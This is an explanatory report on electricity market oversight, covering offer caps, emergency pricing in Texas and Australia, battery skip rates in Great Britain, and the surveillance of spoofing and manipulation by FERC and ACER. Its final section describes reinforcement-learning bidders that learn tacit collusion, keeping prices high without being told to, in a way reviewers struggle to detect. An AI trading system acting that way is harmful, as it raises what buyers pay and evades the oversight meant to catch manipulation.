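If reviewers cannot verify a plant's costs in time, its offer cannot set the price. The operator may reduce the offer to $1,000 or less and still tell the plant to run. If reviewers later confirm that the plant's costs were higher than its earnings, the owner receives the difference as uplift. Before the price is set, reviewers may accept a reasonable estimate of expected costs, because owners often have not bought their gas yet. Uplift paid afterwards covers only actual, verifiable costs, as FERC (2017) confirmed.

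Suppose a plant produces 100 MW for one hour and is the last one the market needs.

| Plant's cost per MWh | When reviewers verify it | Market price | Plant's market revenue | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,400 | Before the price is set | $1,400 | $140,000 | None |
| $1,400 | Afterwards | $1,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| $1,400 | Never | $1,000 | $100,000 | None |
| $2,300 | Before the price is set | $2,000 | $200,000 | $30,000 |

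A late review does not change what the plant's owner earns, but it affects other firms. If the whole market buys 10,000 MW in that hour, late verification lowers the price by $400 per MWh and the market value of the power by $4 million. Buyers without fixed-price contracts save money, and other producers earn less. FERC still wants verified costs to set the price, because a high price encourages customers to use less and producers to supply more. Uplift goes only to the plant whose costs the price did not cover, so it gives nobody else a reason to respond.

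### Too little information when it matters most

The monitors warned FERC that verification would be hardest when it was needed. On very cold days, gas exchanges may report few trades or none, and the gap between buying and selling prices may be too wide to show what gas is worth. The monitor for the Southwest Power Pool, which covers states from North Dakota to Oklahoma, doubted that it could finish its checks before prices were set. California's grid operator predicted that offers above $1,000 would probably not set prices there, and that owners would have to rely on uplift. Large industrial customers said an invoice for expensive gas was not enough, because the monitor would also have to find out why the gas had cost so much.

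Power producers concluded that FERC should remove the offer cap or raise it far enough to make verification unnecessary. Consumer groups in the Midwest replied that timely checks were possible because their monitor already tracked fuel prices. A group of smaller utilities pointed out that few plants would come close to $1,000, and the monitor could already know how much fuel those plants burn.

FERC kept the verification requirement because a cost above $1,000 often means that little spare capacity is left, so the remaining sellers face hardly any competition. It accepted expected costs because time was short, and added the $2,000 limit to address the risk of mistakes. This compromise is reasonable, but it makes the review less strict, because an estimate that looks plausible under time pressure may turn out to be wrong after it has set the price for everyone.

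PJM suggested automating most of this review as well. Software would compare each offer with a benchmark based on a gas price index and accept it if it was within 10% or $100. With a benchmark of $1,050, an offer of $1,130 would pass and one of $1,300 would not. According to PJM's *Energy Offer Verification*, since April 2018 PJM has reduced offers above $1,000 to that amount if they fail its initial validation. The seller can then request an exception and submit supporting documents, so an automatic check again determines whether further review is needed.

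Some costs are harder to estimate than fuel costs. Order 831 also applies to customers who offer to use less electricity, such as a factory that stops a production line. The factory's cost is the value of the production it loses. New England's grid operator told FERC that it could not verify such costs at short notice.

### The western soft cap

For years, FERC used almost the opposite approach for direct sales between firms in the western United States. Under a "soft cap", sellers could charge more than $1,000 per MWh for short-term power, but then had to justify the price to FERC. If the justification was inadequate, FERC could order a refund. Reviewers had plenty of time because they could finish after the power flowed.

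In 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had ordered refunds from electricity sellers without applying the right legal test. US law presumes that a price two firms have freely negotiated is reasonable, and FERC can change it only if it seriously harms the public interest. A seller's failure to prove its costs was therefore not enough to justify a refund.

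As a result, FERC abolished the soft cap in February 2026 and found no basis for refunds from Macquarie Energy, Tenaska Power Services and Shell Energy, according to its *Summaries February 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026). Buyers that had already received refunds from Macquarie and Shell had to pay them back. In June, FERC found "no basis for further Commission action" in the case of Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM), a utility that had also sold power above $1,000, according to its *Summaries June 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026). PNM had filed its justification more than three years earlier, in late 2022.

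Reiter, Hug and colleagues (2026), in *FERC Eliminates WECC Soft Price Cap*, explain why the regulator ended the cap. Organised markets with their own monitoring had expanded across the West, and FERC now had better data and stronger legal powers. After the court's ruling, the cap only flagged contracts that might deserve a closer look, and FERC no longer considered this worth the paperwork.

Reviewers under Order 831 can keep an unjustified offer from setting the price, though they may have only hours to judge it. Soft-cap reviewers had years, but after 2024 they could rarely change anything. The soft cap may have discouraged some sellers from charging extreme prices while they still feared refunds, though the PNM decision does not show how often.

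### Texas: a price that stayed too high

In February 2021, a winter storm disabled power plants and gas supplies across Texas. Early on 15 February, the grid operator, ERCOT, began ordering power cuts to stop the whole grid from collapsing. The cuts peaked at about 20,000 MW.

ERCOT's software calculated prices from the demand that remained after the power cuts, which the plants still running could meet. The price therefore sometimes fell to around $1,200 per MWh, far below the $9,000 cap, while millions of people had no electricity. That evening, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's regulator, ordered ERCOT to make prices reflect the cuts. The commissioners reasoned that electricity is scarcest when customers are being disconnected, so the price should be at its maximum, and ERCOT held it at $9,000.

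ERCOT ended the ordered power cuts just before midnight on 17 February but kept the price at the cap until 9:00 on 19 February, about 33 hours later. In March, Potomac Economics, the market monitor for Texas, estimated that this had added $16 billion to the cost of electricity and recommended correcting the prices. The estimate covered all the power traded at the wrong price. Many firms had both bought and sold power, or had fixed their prices in advance, so a correction would have moved much less money between them.

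ERCOT argued that the emergency had continued after the power cuts ended. Reserves were still low, and high prices encouraged generators to keep running and factories to stay offline. The commission later refused to correct the prices because firms had already acted on them and changing them would have shifted losses to others.

These arguments are strongest for the first few hours, when demand could have returned faster than supply. They are weaker for keeping the price at $9,000 for another day, because the commission had justified its order by the power cuts themselves. The monitor's view that the $9,000 price should have ended when the cuts did fits that justification better.

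The energy company Luminant challenged the commission's orders in court. A Texas appeals court ruled in its favour in March 2023, finding that the commission had set a price itself instead of leaving it to competition. The Texas Supreme Court reversed that judgment in June 2024 and upheld the orders. It ruled that the commission had the authority to issue them, but did not endorse the decision to keep prices at the cap for 33 extra hours.

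People in Texas had time to think, and their first decision corrected a real flaw in the software. Their expensive mistake was not withdrawing the order once the reason for it had gone. Texas has since lowered the cap to $5,000, and a state law passed in 2021 requires emergency pricing rules to take effect once prices have been at the cap for 12 hours within a day. This automatically limits how long a human decision like the one in 2021 can keep prices at their maximum.

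### Australia: prices too low for plants to run

In June 2022, Australian coal plants had broken down, winter demand was high and the war in Ukraine had made coal and gas expensive. The National Electricity Market, which covers the country's east and south, has an automatic safeguard against long periods of extreme prices. At the time, a cap of A$300 per MWh took effect if the five-minute prices over seven days added up to more than A$1,359,100, an average of about A$674 per MWh.

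Queensland reached the threshold on 12 June, followed by New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia on 13 June. Unlike a circuit breaker in futures trading, the resulting price cap did not stop the market, but it was below some producers' fuel costs. If gas costs A$40 per gigajoule and a plant needs 11 gigajoules per megawatt-hour, its fuel costs A$440 per megawatt-hour. With the price capped at A$300, the plant loses A$140 on every megawatt-hour. Owners could apply for compensation later, but many withdrew their plants from the market instead.

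Staff at the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) then had to prevent shortages manually. They worked out when and where power would run short, chose plants and directed their owners to make them available. By 14 June, they were directing about 5,000 MW. These directions prevented blackouts, but each one changed what the remaining plants needed to do, and staff had to issue many at the last minute.

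At 14:05 on 15 June, AEMO suspended the market in every region for the first time in its history. It set prices from a schedule based on average prices over the previous four weeks, with compensation for plants whose costs were higher. Computers still calculated instructions for the plants. The suspension helped mainly by showing staff earlier which plants would be available, so they could plan for gaps instead of discovering them shortly before they had to fill them.

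AEMO restored trading in two steps. Once broken plants had returned to service and owners were offering enough power again, it let the market set prices from 4:00 on 23 June but kept the suspension formally in place. Staff watched for more than a day to see whether the market could meet demand without large numbers of directions. AEMO lifted the suspension at 14:00 on 24 June, nine days after it began. The two steps meant staff could easily reverse the decision if the market failed again. ERCOT, in contrast, went straight from the $9,000 cap back to normal pricing.

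Australia's rule-makers raised the emergency cap to A$600 from December 2022. At that level, the gas plant in the example could have covered its fuel costs, and AEMO might not have had to direct it. The previous cap was meant to protect buyers without manual intervention, but because it was too low for 2022 fuel prices, it created far more manual work than staff could manage.

### Great Britain: when cheaper batteries are slower to call

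In Great Britain, trading for each half-hour closes an hour before delivery. Control-room engineers at the National Energy System Operator (NESO) then continually balance supply and demand by accepting offers from plants and batteries to produce more, and bids to produce less or consume more.

A skip happens when engineers pay more for one of these actions although a cheaper one was available. LCP Delta's *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024), which NESO commissioned from the energy consultancy, worked out which offers and bids would have met the need most cheaply in each five-minute period, then compared them with what the engineers did:

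skip rate = volume of the cheapest suitable actions not used ÷ total volume of the cheapest suitable actions

Suppose the control room needs another 100 MW for half an hour. Ten batteries each offer 10 MW at £100 per MWh, and one gas plant offers 100 MW at £120. If an engineer takes 20 seconds to prepare and send each instruction, dispatching the gas plant takes 20 seconds and dispatching all ten batteries takes more than three minutes. Choosing the gas plant costs £1,000 more and produces a skip rate of 100%. If the engineer has time to dispatch four batteries and takes the other 60 MW from the gas plant, the skip rate falls to 60%.

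NESO's systems dated from a time when a few large power stations did most of the balancing. Traders, investors and battery operators told LCP Delta in 2023 that outdated software and manual processes favoured large plants, which were simpler to instruct. They also noticed that engineers had different habits. Control room staff did not know exactly how much energy each battery had left. They at first limited battery instructions to 15 minutes and later raised the limit to 30.

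### Skip rates before and after bulk dispatch

In December 2023, the operator launched the Open Balancing Platform, which can send hundreds of instructions with a single command. The operator had to switch off this "bulk dispatch" function for batteries the same month because of technical faults, and relaunched it in January 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain’s battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy*.

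Skip rates for batteries have fallen since then, but the figures come from different methods.

| Period | Battery skip rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to May 2023 | 80% | Letter from the battery industry |
| 2023 | 93% for offers, 94% for bids | LCP Delta |
| January to July 2024 | 83% for offers, 78% for bids | LCP Delta |
| First half of 2025 | 49% | NESO's later method |
| First half of 2026 | 38% | NESO's later method |
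| July 2026 | about 44% | NESO's later method |

The 80% figure comes from an open letter by the Electricity Storage Network, a trade body, reported in Energy-Storage.news' *UK* (2023). The two half-year figures come from ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). The large drop between LCP Delta's last figure and NESO's first may partly reflect the change of method. NESO explains in *Skip rates* that it cannot recalculate rates before December 2024 because it did not keep all the data.

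The skip rate depends heavily on how it is calculated. An older method counted every offer cheaper than the most expensive one accepted, even if the control room did not need that much power. For 2023, that method gave an overall skip rate of 87% for offers. LCP Delta counted only the volume needed and got 71%.

Other figures suggest that the software helped NESO make more use of batteries. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, the volume of energy that NESO instructed batteries to supply or absorb rose by 425%, while the number of instructions rose by 1,347%. The average instruction therefore shrank by almost two-thirds, and engineers had found small instructions slow to send by hand. The battery fleet also grew during this time, so the software does not account for the whole increase.

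Modo Energy's *Skip rates* (2024) gives a rough comparison between automated and manual dispatch. The average battery skip rate fell from 90% in December 2023 to 76% in August 2024. For actions to resolve network problems, which still relied on manual dispatch, it fell only from 97% to 91%. This is consistent with manual dispatch limiting battery use, but location also matters for network problems, so a cheap battery in the wrong place may not help.

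### The figures for 2026

The skip rate across all technologies fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December, according to *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by Craig Dyke, NESO's director of system operations. It averaged 31% in the first half of 2026, just above the target of 30%, but rose to 39% in July, according to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026).

For batteries, the July skip rate was about the same as a year earlier. The volume of battery actions that would have been cheapest had grown from 138 to 374 gigawatt-hours, and the skipped volume had grown in proportion, from 61 to 166 gigawatt-hours. NESO used far more battery energy, but not a larger share of what was available.

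Battery analysts are more critical. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) found that NESO had accepted almost exactly the same amount of battery energy that summer as the year before, although batteries had offered more than twice as much. By Modo's count, NESO took only 5% of the battery offers that were cheap enough to use in August, down from 12% a year earlier. NESO's own method gave a skip rate of 45% for battery offers in July, which means it used 55%. The gap between 5% and 55% probably comes mainly from how each side counts the offers the control room could have used. Modo's figures are therefore better evidence of a worsening trend than of the true share of battery energy that engineers wrongly ignored.

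### When skipping is the right decision

Engineers can have a high skip rate without making mistakes. Suppose a battery in a congested part of Scotland plans to sell its energy at 18:00. Engineers can pay it to hold back, but it will still be full at 18:30 and can sell the same energy then, so they may have to pay again. Reducing a gas plant's output for the whole evening might cost more per megawatt-hour at first but less in total. The skip rate treats every five minutes separately, so it counts the cheaper overall decision as a skip.

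NESO consulted on this problem in October and November 2026. Its options include limiting how often it dispatches a battery during a period of congestion and using other plants first. Engineers may also hold batteries in reserve because batteries can respond within seconds if something fails. Slower plants need earlier instructions, and if conditions then change, the batteries may turn out to have been cheaper.

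NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, a statistical study of 25 hypotheses about the causes of skips, found that decisions by individual engineers had a weak effect and the division of work between geographical zones had a strong one. Engineers in one zone could accept an expensive action while a cheaper one was available in another. The Open Balancing Platform had a moderate effect, which suggests that automation introduced some skips. NESO was studying its own staff and acknowledged clear limitations in its analysis of individual engineers, so the result does not rule out that their habits matter. Still, giving engineers a better view of the whole country would probably reduce skips more than replacing cautious engineers with bolder ones.

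### What manual dispatch costs

The direct cost of skips appears small. LCP Delta (2025), checking NESO's calculations, found costs of £0.6 million to £2.5 million in individual months. NESO spent £302 million on balancing in July 2026, so even the higher figure is less than 1% of a typical month's bill. The loss to battery owners can be more serious. Some investors told LCP Delta that they had held back from British projects because batteries earned much less from balancing than expected. If fewer people build batteries, consumers may later pay more for balancing, and monthly skip costs do not include this possible increase.

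Manual dispatch will also become harder as the number of units grows. Great Britain had 7.5 GW of large batteries at the end of 2025, and the government wants 23 to 27 GW by 2030. If the average battery is 50 MW, the number of units would grow from 150 to around 500. The control room already took more than 200,000 actions in June 2026, almost five a minute. NESO has responded with more staff as well as more software, and it plans to have a battery dispatch engineer on duty around the clock.

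An engineer who instructs a gas plant by hand decides which plant runs, for how long and at what output. In bulk dispatch, where one command can send 300 battery instructions, the engineer can still decide how much energy the system needs and when, but the software chooses the batteries. Reading all 300 instructions for one second each would take five minutes. By then, the need might have changed, and the system would lose much of the advantage of batteries that respond within seconds.

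The old way of working gave engineers more control over each action, but it also made large gas plants more attractive because they needed fewer instructions. For routine balancing, there is little reason to keep giving those plants that advantage. Engineers' time is better spent on congestion, where the cheapest action now might make the next half-hour more expensive and they can weigh the cost over the whole evening.

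Engineers still need to be able to manage without the software. The faults of December 2023 forced the operator to stop using bulk dispatch soon after its launch, when large plants could still do most of the balancing. In July 2026, planned maintenance took important parts of the main dispatch system offline for 206 minutes. NESO could choose a suitable day for the maintenance, but an unexpected failure could happen on a difficult one. With hundreds of batteries and fewer large plants, engineers could not keep up by sending instructions one at a time. They would need a simpler fallback, such as standing instructions for groups of batteries, and regular practice in using it.

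## Finding abuse after the trade

Control-room engineers may have only minutes to choose between a battery and a gas plant. Regulators looking for market abuse have much longer, because they examine orders and trades from days, months or years earlier. Computers search the records for suspicious patterns, and people decide which ones to investigate.

### From an order to a penalty

Suppose power for 18:00–19:00 is trading at €90 per MWh and a trader wants to buy 40 MW. The trader's program first places orders to sell 200 MW, which the trader does not intend to fill. Other sellers think supply has increased and lower their prices to €84. The program buys 40 MW at that price and cancels its sell orders. The trader has saved €240 through this trick, known as spoofing.

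ACER receives the records of these orders, and its automatic screen may flag a trader who cancelled large sell orders just after buying. An analyst then has to look for an innocent reason, such as a new forecast of less wind, which would also make an honest seller withdraw. If the pattern still looks suspicious, ACER notifies the national regulator, which can open an investigation.

The exchange must look for abuse as well. Under REMIT, exchanges, brokers and similar firms have to send the national regulator and ACER a suspicious transaction and order report within four weeks of learning of a possible breach.

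The EU figures for these stages come from ACER's quarterly bulletin and its yearly review, *National regulatory authorities’ activities related to suspicious transactions and order reports* (2026).

| Stage | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Order and trade records | More than 80 million a day | Early 2026 |
| ACER's notifications to national regulators | 25 | Year to March 2026 |
| Reports from exchanges and brokers | 204 | 2025 |
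| Potential breach cases under review | 453 | End of March 2026 |
| Decisions | 8 | 2025 |
| Fines | About €1.2 million | Year to March 2026 |

Each row counts something different, so these numbers do not form a single conversion rate. The 453 cases come from several sources and may be years old, while the 204 reports all date from 2025. Several reports can also become one case. Only three of the eight decisions in 2025 began with a report from an exchange or broker.

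The total for fines depends heavily on which twelve months are counted. In calendar year 2025 it was €13.06 million, but €12 million of that came from two French decisions, against Danske Commodities and Equinor. Both decisions are under appeal, and they came too early in the year to count in the later twelve-month figure.

The table omits automatic alerts because ACER publishes them only as monthly averages, in a chart whose scale ends at 80,000. At about 54 million records a day in 2025, that is at most one alert for every 20,000 records. Both the number of alerts and the number that ACER assesses have risen in recent years.

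Even this small fraction takes a lot of work to check. If 60,000 alerts arrived in a month and each took ten minutes, checking them would take 10,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 60 full-time analysts. ACER assesses some alerts by hand and others with statistical methods.

### Why the number of reports doubled

Exchanges and brokers sent 102 reports in 2024 and 204 in 2025. Since May 2024, they have also had to report companies that fail to publish inside information, such as a power plant failure, properly and on time. Part of the increase came from one firm that set up a new surveillance system for this and sent 35 reports between December 2024 and March 2025, many of them about the same companies.

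The 35 reports concerned only six cases, and 21 of the reports were about the same case. After the national regulator asked how the firm produced its reports, the firm recalibrated its alerts and began to group those about the same company. Until then, it had left much of the work of analysing alerts to the regulator.

The software does not explain the whole increase, because reports of market manipulation alone rose from 84 to 149. The number of exchanges and brokers that sent at least one report also rose, from 22 to 30. More reports can result from better surveillance as well as more abuse, so the figures do not show that manipulation increased.

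ACER rated 98% of the 2025 reports as good or fair. It marks each report on up to ten items, such as the products, the parties and the order numbers, and averages the marks. A complete report can therefore score well even if the suspicion behind it turns out to be wrong.

Of the 24 national regulators that answered ACER's survey, 15 asked for more analysis of what the trader had done and how it had affected the market. On average, regulators had to ask the sender for more information about 40% of reports and gave 13% a lower priority because those reports were not relevant enough.

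### Cases that wait for years

A national regulator first reviews a case to decide whether to investigate it formally. If the investigation finds a breach, the case moves to enforcement, where the responsible authority decides on a penalty. The table shows how far cases that began with reports from exchanges and brokers had progressed by the end of January 2026.

| Stage reached | Opened in 2023 | Opened in 2024 | Opened in 2025 |
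|---|---|---|---|
| Initial review | 48% | 49% | 78% |
| Investigation | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| Enforcement | None | 5% | 2% |
| Closed | 48% | 37% | 10% |

Regulators had taken 22% of the 2025 cases past initial review, but only 12% were under investigation or in enforcement. They had closed the other 10%, finding no breach in eight cases and merging two with existing ones.

The older cases are more worrying. Almost half of those from 2023 were still in initial review after at least two years. Some may have got further than the table shows, because national regulators do not always update ACER promptly.

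Lack of staff probably explains much of the delay. Nine regulators told ACER that limited resources, including staff and IT, made it harder to handle reports. The EU's Gas Market Task Force found that some national regulators had nobody working on such cases. Some countries also have short limitation periods, after which a regulator can no longer act, so a case may expire before the regulator gets to it.

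Fines also varied widely in 2025, from about €5,000 for each of two Bulgarian companies that had failed to disclose information properly to €8 million for Danske Commodities. These cases involved different breaches, so the gap does not prove that similar conduct is treated differently. But the task force also found that most member states had not yet aligned their penalties with the revised REMIT.

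Even successful cases take a long time. In November 2025, Spain's regulator fined Enet Energy €1 million, less a 40% discount, for eight attempts to manipulate the Spanish gas market in 2023. In December 2025, the Finnish Energy Authority found that Kinect Energy Sweden's mistaken offer in the November 2023 auction had breached the ban on market manipulation. It called the error negligent and proposed that Finland's Market Court fine the company.

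### How FERC narrows down its alerts

FERC's surveillance staff can see more of how an alert leads to an investigation, because one office handles most of the process. The office receives about 39 gigabytes of data a day from six organised electricity markets. Each month it runs 160 electricity screens and dashboards, covering more than 44,000 trading hubs and pricing points, according to FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025).

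When a screen raises an alert, staff first check whether market conditions explain it, which they usually do. Staff record the remaining concerns as surveillance reviews. If a review does not settle the matter, they open an inquiry and may call the company and ask for its trading data. If they still suspect a violation, they refer the case to FERC's investigators.

| Fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) | Gas | Electricity |
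|---|---|---|
| Surveillance reviews | 1,780 | 1,920 |
| Inquiries | 24 | 36 |
| Referrals for investigation | 1 | 10 |

About one gas review in 74 led to an inquiry, compared with one electricity review in 53. These figures are closer to a conversion rate than the European ones, though a few inquiries carry over from one year to the next. They also leave out the largest step, in which staff dismiss alerts before the first row of the table. Outsiders cannot tell how many alerts were dismissed, because FERC no longer publishes the number its screens raise now that staff rely more on dashboards with adjustable settings.

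A program could not easily find abuse on its own, as one inquiry shows. Suppose a company sells 10,000 MMBtu of gas at $2.80 when others are getting $3.00, giving up $2,000. If the sales lower the market's published price by 5 cents, the company earns $5,000 on a financial position that gains when the price of 100,000 MMBtu falls. Selling at a loss can therefore be a sign of manipulation.

FERC's screens found a similar pattern at a trading hub in the western United States. For several months, a company with a large share of the market had sold gas below other sellers' prices while holding a financial position that would profit if prices fell. The position was larger than the company's sales, which made it look speculative. Staff contacted the company and learned that it was buying additional gas from producers and processors. The financial position protected the value of that gas, so staff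 closed the inquiry.

Another inquiry concerned a gas-fired plant that had received more uplift in a month than any other generator. Much of its revenue came from equipment that it offered at nearly twice the reference level. A phone call established that the offers were close to the plant's real costs and that its owner had not updated the reference levels. The owner then contacted the market monitor to correct them.

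### What a low referral rate can mean

Only 11 of FERC's 3,700 reviews led to a referral. The low number could mean that abuse is rare, that the alerts are poor or that too few people are available to follow them up.

A screen for abusive trading can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it examines a million trading patterns, 100 of which are abusive, and detects 90% of the abusive patterns but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would then flag 90 abusive patterns and 9,999 honest ones.

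| | Patterns | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

The screen finds nine out of ten abusive patterns, but fewer than 1% of its alerts are genuine. If it flagged only 0.1% of honest patterns, about 8% of its alerts would be genuine. A regulator could also raise the share of genuine alerts by flagging only the most blatant cases, but it would then miss more abuse. The share of alerts that lead to a referral is therefore a poor measure of how good the screen is.

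To judge the screen, a regulator needs to know how much abuse it misses. The regulator could test this by running the screen on records from proven cases, or by adding invented examples of abuse to real data. FERC uses past investigations to develop new screens, which helps against schemes it already knows about, but a program that manipulates prices in a new way might not trigger an alert.

European regulators closed 30 of the cases from 2023 and 2024 in the year or so before February 2026. They found no breach in 21 and merged two with other cases. Three ended with warning letters and four with a finding of a breach. In one of those four, the judicial authority imposed no fine, and in another the regulator took no further action. These outcomes suggest that many suspicions are mistaken, but they may not be typical, because cases without a breach can be quicker to close than complicated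 ones.

The evidence of a staff shortage is much stronger in the EU than in the US, because many old EU cases have not got past initial review. FERC had no comparable backlog at the inquiry stage, where only nine of the 60 inquiries opened in fiscal 2025 were still open at the end of the year. Staffing could still affect how many alerts become inquiries. FERC's figures do not show whether abuse in US markets is rare or just hard to find.

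### Who is behind an order

European regulators often do not know whether a person or a program placed an order. Only 671 of the 21,169 registered participants had declared algorithmic trading by early 2026, and ACER warns that failing to notify may itself breach REMIT. This lack of information also weakens supervision before anything goes wrong, because a regulator has little reason to ask for the tests and risk controls of an algorithm it does not know exists.

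From 29 October 2027, reports of trades in standard electricity and gas contracts will include a code for the algorithm that placed or concluded them. Suppose a company runs five programs and one of them regularly cancels large orders just after trading in the opposite direction. Today its orders are mixed with those of the other four, and the company's overall behaviour may look normal. An analyst could use the code to separate them. The regulator will still need the company's own records to find out what the program was trying to do.

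An order may also come from a company other than the account holder. Under direct electronic access, an exchange member lets a client firm use its trading account to send orders straight to the market, through either the member's computer systems or the client's own.

This can cause two kinds of screening error. In the spoofing example, the trader could place the 200 MW of false sell orders through one exchange member and buy the 40 MW through another. One account then shows only cancelled sell orders and the other only a purchase, so neither looks like spoofing. Conversely, two unrelated clients might use the same member's account. If one cancels a large sell order because of a new forecast just after the other has bought power, the member appears to have manipulated the price.

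Some clients also pass their access on to their own clients, which puts several companies between the exchange and whoever controls the strategy. The Spanish consultancy that traded under 35 identities was similarly removed from the exchange because it used borrowed certificates.

Members must declare this access and say whether they allow clients to pass it on, but ACER has found that firms often misunderstand the registration form. A client that only uses the service should not declare itself a provider, and trading on another company's behalf is a separate activity. Clients must also register as market participants themselves. In the Netherlands, dozens of traders did so only after ACM took action.

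### ACER's new data and powers

ACER is changing what data it collects as well as how it searches for abuse. Under new reporting rules that took effect on 29 April 2026 and will apply in stages, it will receive data on firms' exposures, which should show more clearly how much a company stands to gain or lose from a price change. The western gas inquiry showed that knowing a company's other holdings can greatly change how an analyst interprets a sale. FERC's staff already use data on financial positions from the futures regulator, the CFTC.

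ACER shares alerts with national regulators continuously, in addition to its formal notifications. It has begun a series of articles on algorithmic trading that will cover the kinds of abuse algorithms make easier. New rules for the firms that send it trading data should make the records more reliable, which matters because screening cannot detect a pattern if half the orders are missing.

More data will not help much if nobody investigates the suspicious trading it reveals. The 2024 revision of REMIT therefore gave ACER powers to investigate suspected cross-border abuse, including by inspecting companies' premises and requesting information. ACER was due to start using these powers in the second half of 2026. Until then, it mainly handled suspicious cases by analysing data, notifying national regulators and coordinating their work.

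In 2025, France's regulator fined a Danish and a Norwegian company for acting together in auctions of pipeline capacity between France and Spain. ACER's investigative powers are meant to help with cross-border cases like this. One national regulator told ACER that national law limited how it could investigate foreign companies. An investigation led by ACER could gather evidence in several countries and help a regulator that has no specialist staff.

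National authorities will still decide on penalties, so the new powers will not remove differences between fines or delays in court. The powers also depend on cooperation between ACER and national regulators, which is not always good. ACER complains that national regulators sometimes tell it about a case only after closing it. Eight regulators said they never used ACER as a source when following up reports.

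### Deterrence and prevention

People who review a trade afterwards have more time than any control on live intraday trading allows. They can question the trader, compare several markets and ask the company to explain its program. But the trade has already happened, so the review protects the market mainly by deterring other firms.

How well this works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a firm gains G from manipulation and has a probability p of being caught, in which case it must return the gain and pay a penalty F:

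expected profit = (1 − p) × G − p × F

Manipulation stops being profitable when p, the chance of being caught, is greater than G ÷ (G + F), where G is the gain and F is the penalty. In fiscal 2025, FERC approved 11 settlements of investigations in which companies returned $13.73 million and paid $22.84 million in penalties. If the money returned equalled everything they had gained, a firm that cared only about money would be deterred only if it expected FERC to catch it more than about 38% of the time (13.73 ÷ 36.57).

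This is a rough guide, because the settlements also cover violations other than manipulation, and companies may not have returned all of their gains. Legal costs and damage to a firm's reputation lower the threshold. In Spain, the fines for flooding the exchange were smaller than the estimated gains, so the fines alone would not have deterred it even if detection had been certain.

FERC's guidance of November 2026 rejects the defence that a firm's software was to blame, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). The guidance recommends that companies keep the prompts and instructions they use to train AI trading models, which would give investigators evidence of what people had asked a program to do. Baker Botts also notes that a company that refuses to settle a manipulation case can have a federal court decide it, with a jury if the company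 wants one. This protects the company but can add to the delay.

Deterrence is less effective against mistakes than against deliberate abuse. The threat of a fine may persuade a company to improve its controls, but it cannot stop a mistyped order the way a cap on bids can. The Finnish authority's decision on Kinect came two years after the auction and left the auction prices unchanged.

Spoofing is harder to prevent automatically, because each order is valid and the abuse lies in the trader's intention to cancel. A limit strict enough to stop it would also stop honest traders from withdrawing offers when the forecast changes. Spoofing therefore requires human review after the trade, and regulators could make that review a stronger deterrent by deciding cases sooner. Exchange staff can often act before the regulator has decided whether to investigate, because they see the orders on the same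 day and can question the trader or suspend a program.

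## Trading systems that learn their own strategies

If a firm's trading program follows written rules, an investigator who suspects spoofing can look for a rule that places large sell orders and cancels them after a purchase. A system that learns by trial and error could behave the same way without containing such a rule. Its developers give it a goal, such as profit, and data or a simulated market to practise on, and it learns which orders serve that goal. A reviewer can read the goal and the training data but may not find the strategy stated anywhere.

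Most of the algorithms that Dutch firms described to ACM still followed rules set by traders. But *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) reports that electricity firms are increasingly experimenting with systems that learn how to bid. Researchers have mainly studied whether several such systems could learn to keep prices high together without being told to, which economists call tacit collusion.

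### Two generators learning to bid

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually favours those that earn the most. Suppose generators A and B compete every hour to supply 100 MW. Either could supply all of it at a cost of €40 per MWh, and each can offer its power at €60 or €70. The generator with the lower offer supplies all 100 MW at the price it offered, and if the offers are equal, they share the sale.

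| A's offer | B's offer | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60 | €60 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| €60 | €70 | €2,000 | €0 |
| €70 | €60 | €0 | €2,000 |
| €70 | €70 | €1,500 | €1,500 |

A generator earns more in any single hour by offering €60, whatever its competitor does, but over many hours both would earn more if they kept offering €70.

Suppose both generators use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table that gives a value to each offer in each situation, where the situation is the pair of offers from the previous hour. Every hour, it goes through three steps:

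1. It usually makes the offer with the highest value in its table, but sometimes tries one at random.
2. The market clears, and the program records its profit.
3. It updates the value of the offer it has just made:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the weight of the latest experience and δ is the weight of future profits. Let α be 0.1 and δ be 0.9.

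If both generators keep offering €70, A's present and future profits are worth €1,500 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = €15,000. Suppose the value of undercutting in A's table is €16,000, so A's program offers €60. It earns €2,000, but B's program then offers €60 too. The best value in A's new situation is €10,000, the value of both staying at €60. The update lowers the value of undercutting to 0.9 × €16,000 + 0.1 × (€2,000 + 0.9 × €10,000) = €15,500. After A undercuts twice more with the same result, the value falls to €14,645. That is less than the €15,000 for staying at €70, so A's program stops undercutting.

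If B's program has learned the same thing, buyers pay €1,000 an hour more than they would at €60. Nobody programmed either one to punish a price cut. A reviewer could still work out the strategy from the tables, because each has only eight values. Larger systems use neural networks rather than tables. The networks that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used have 65,536 adjustable weights between the two inner layers alone, and reading them would not reveal a bidding strategy. A reviewer has to test the system's behaviour instead, for example by making one generator undercut the others and watching how they respond.

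### Pricing programs and AI traders

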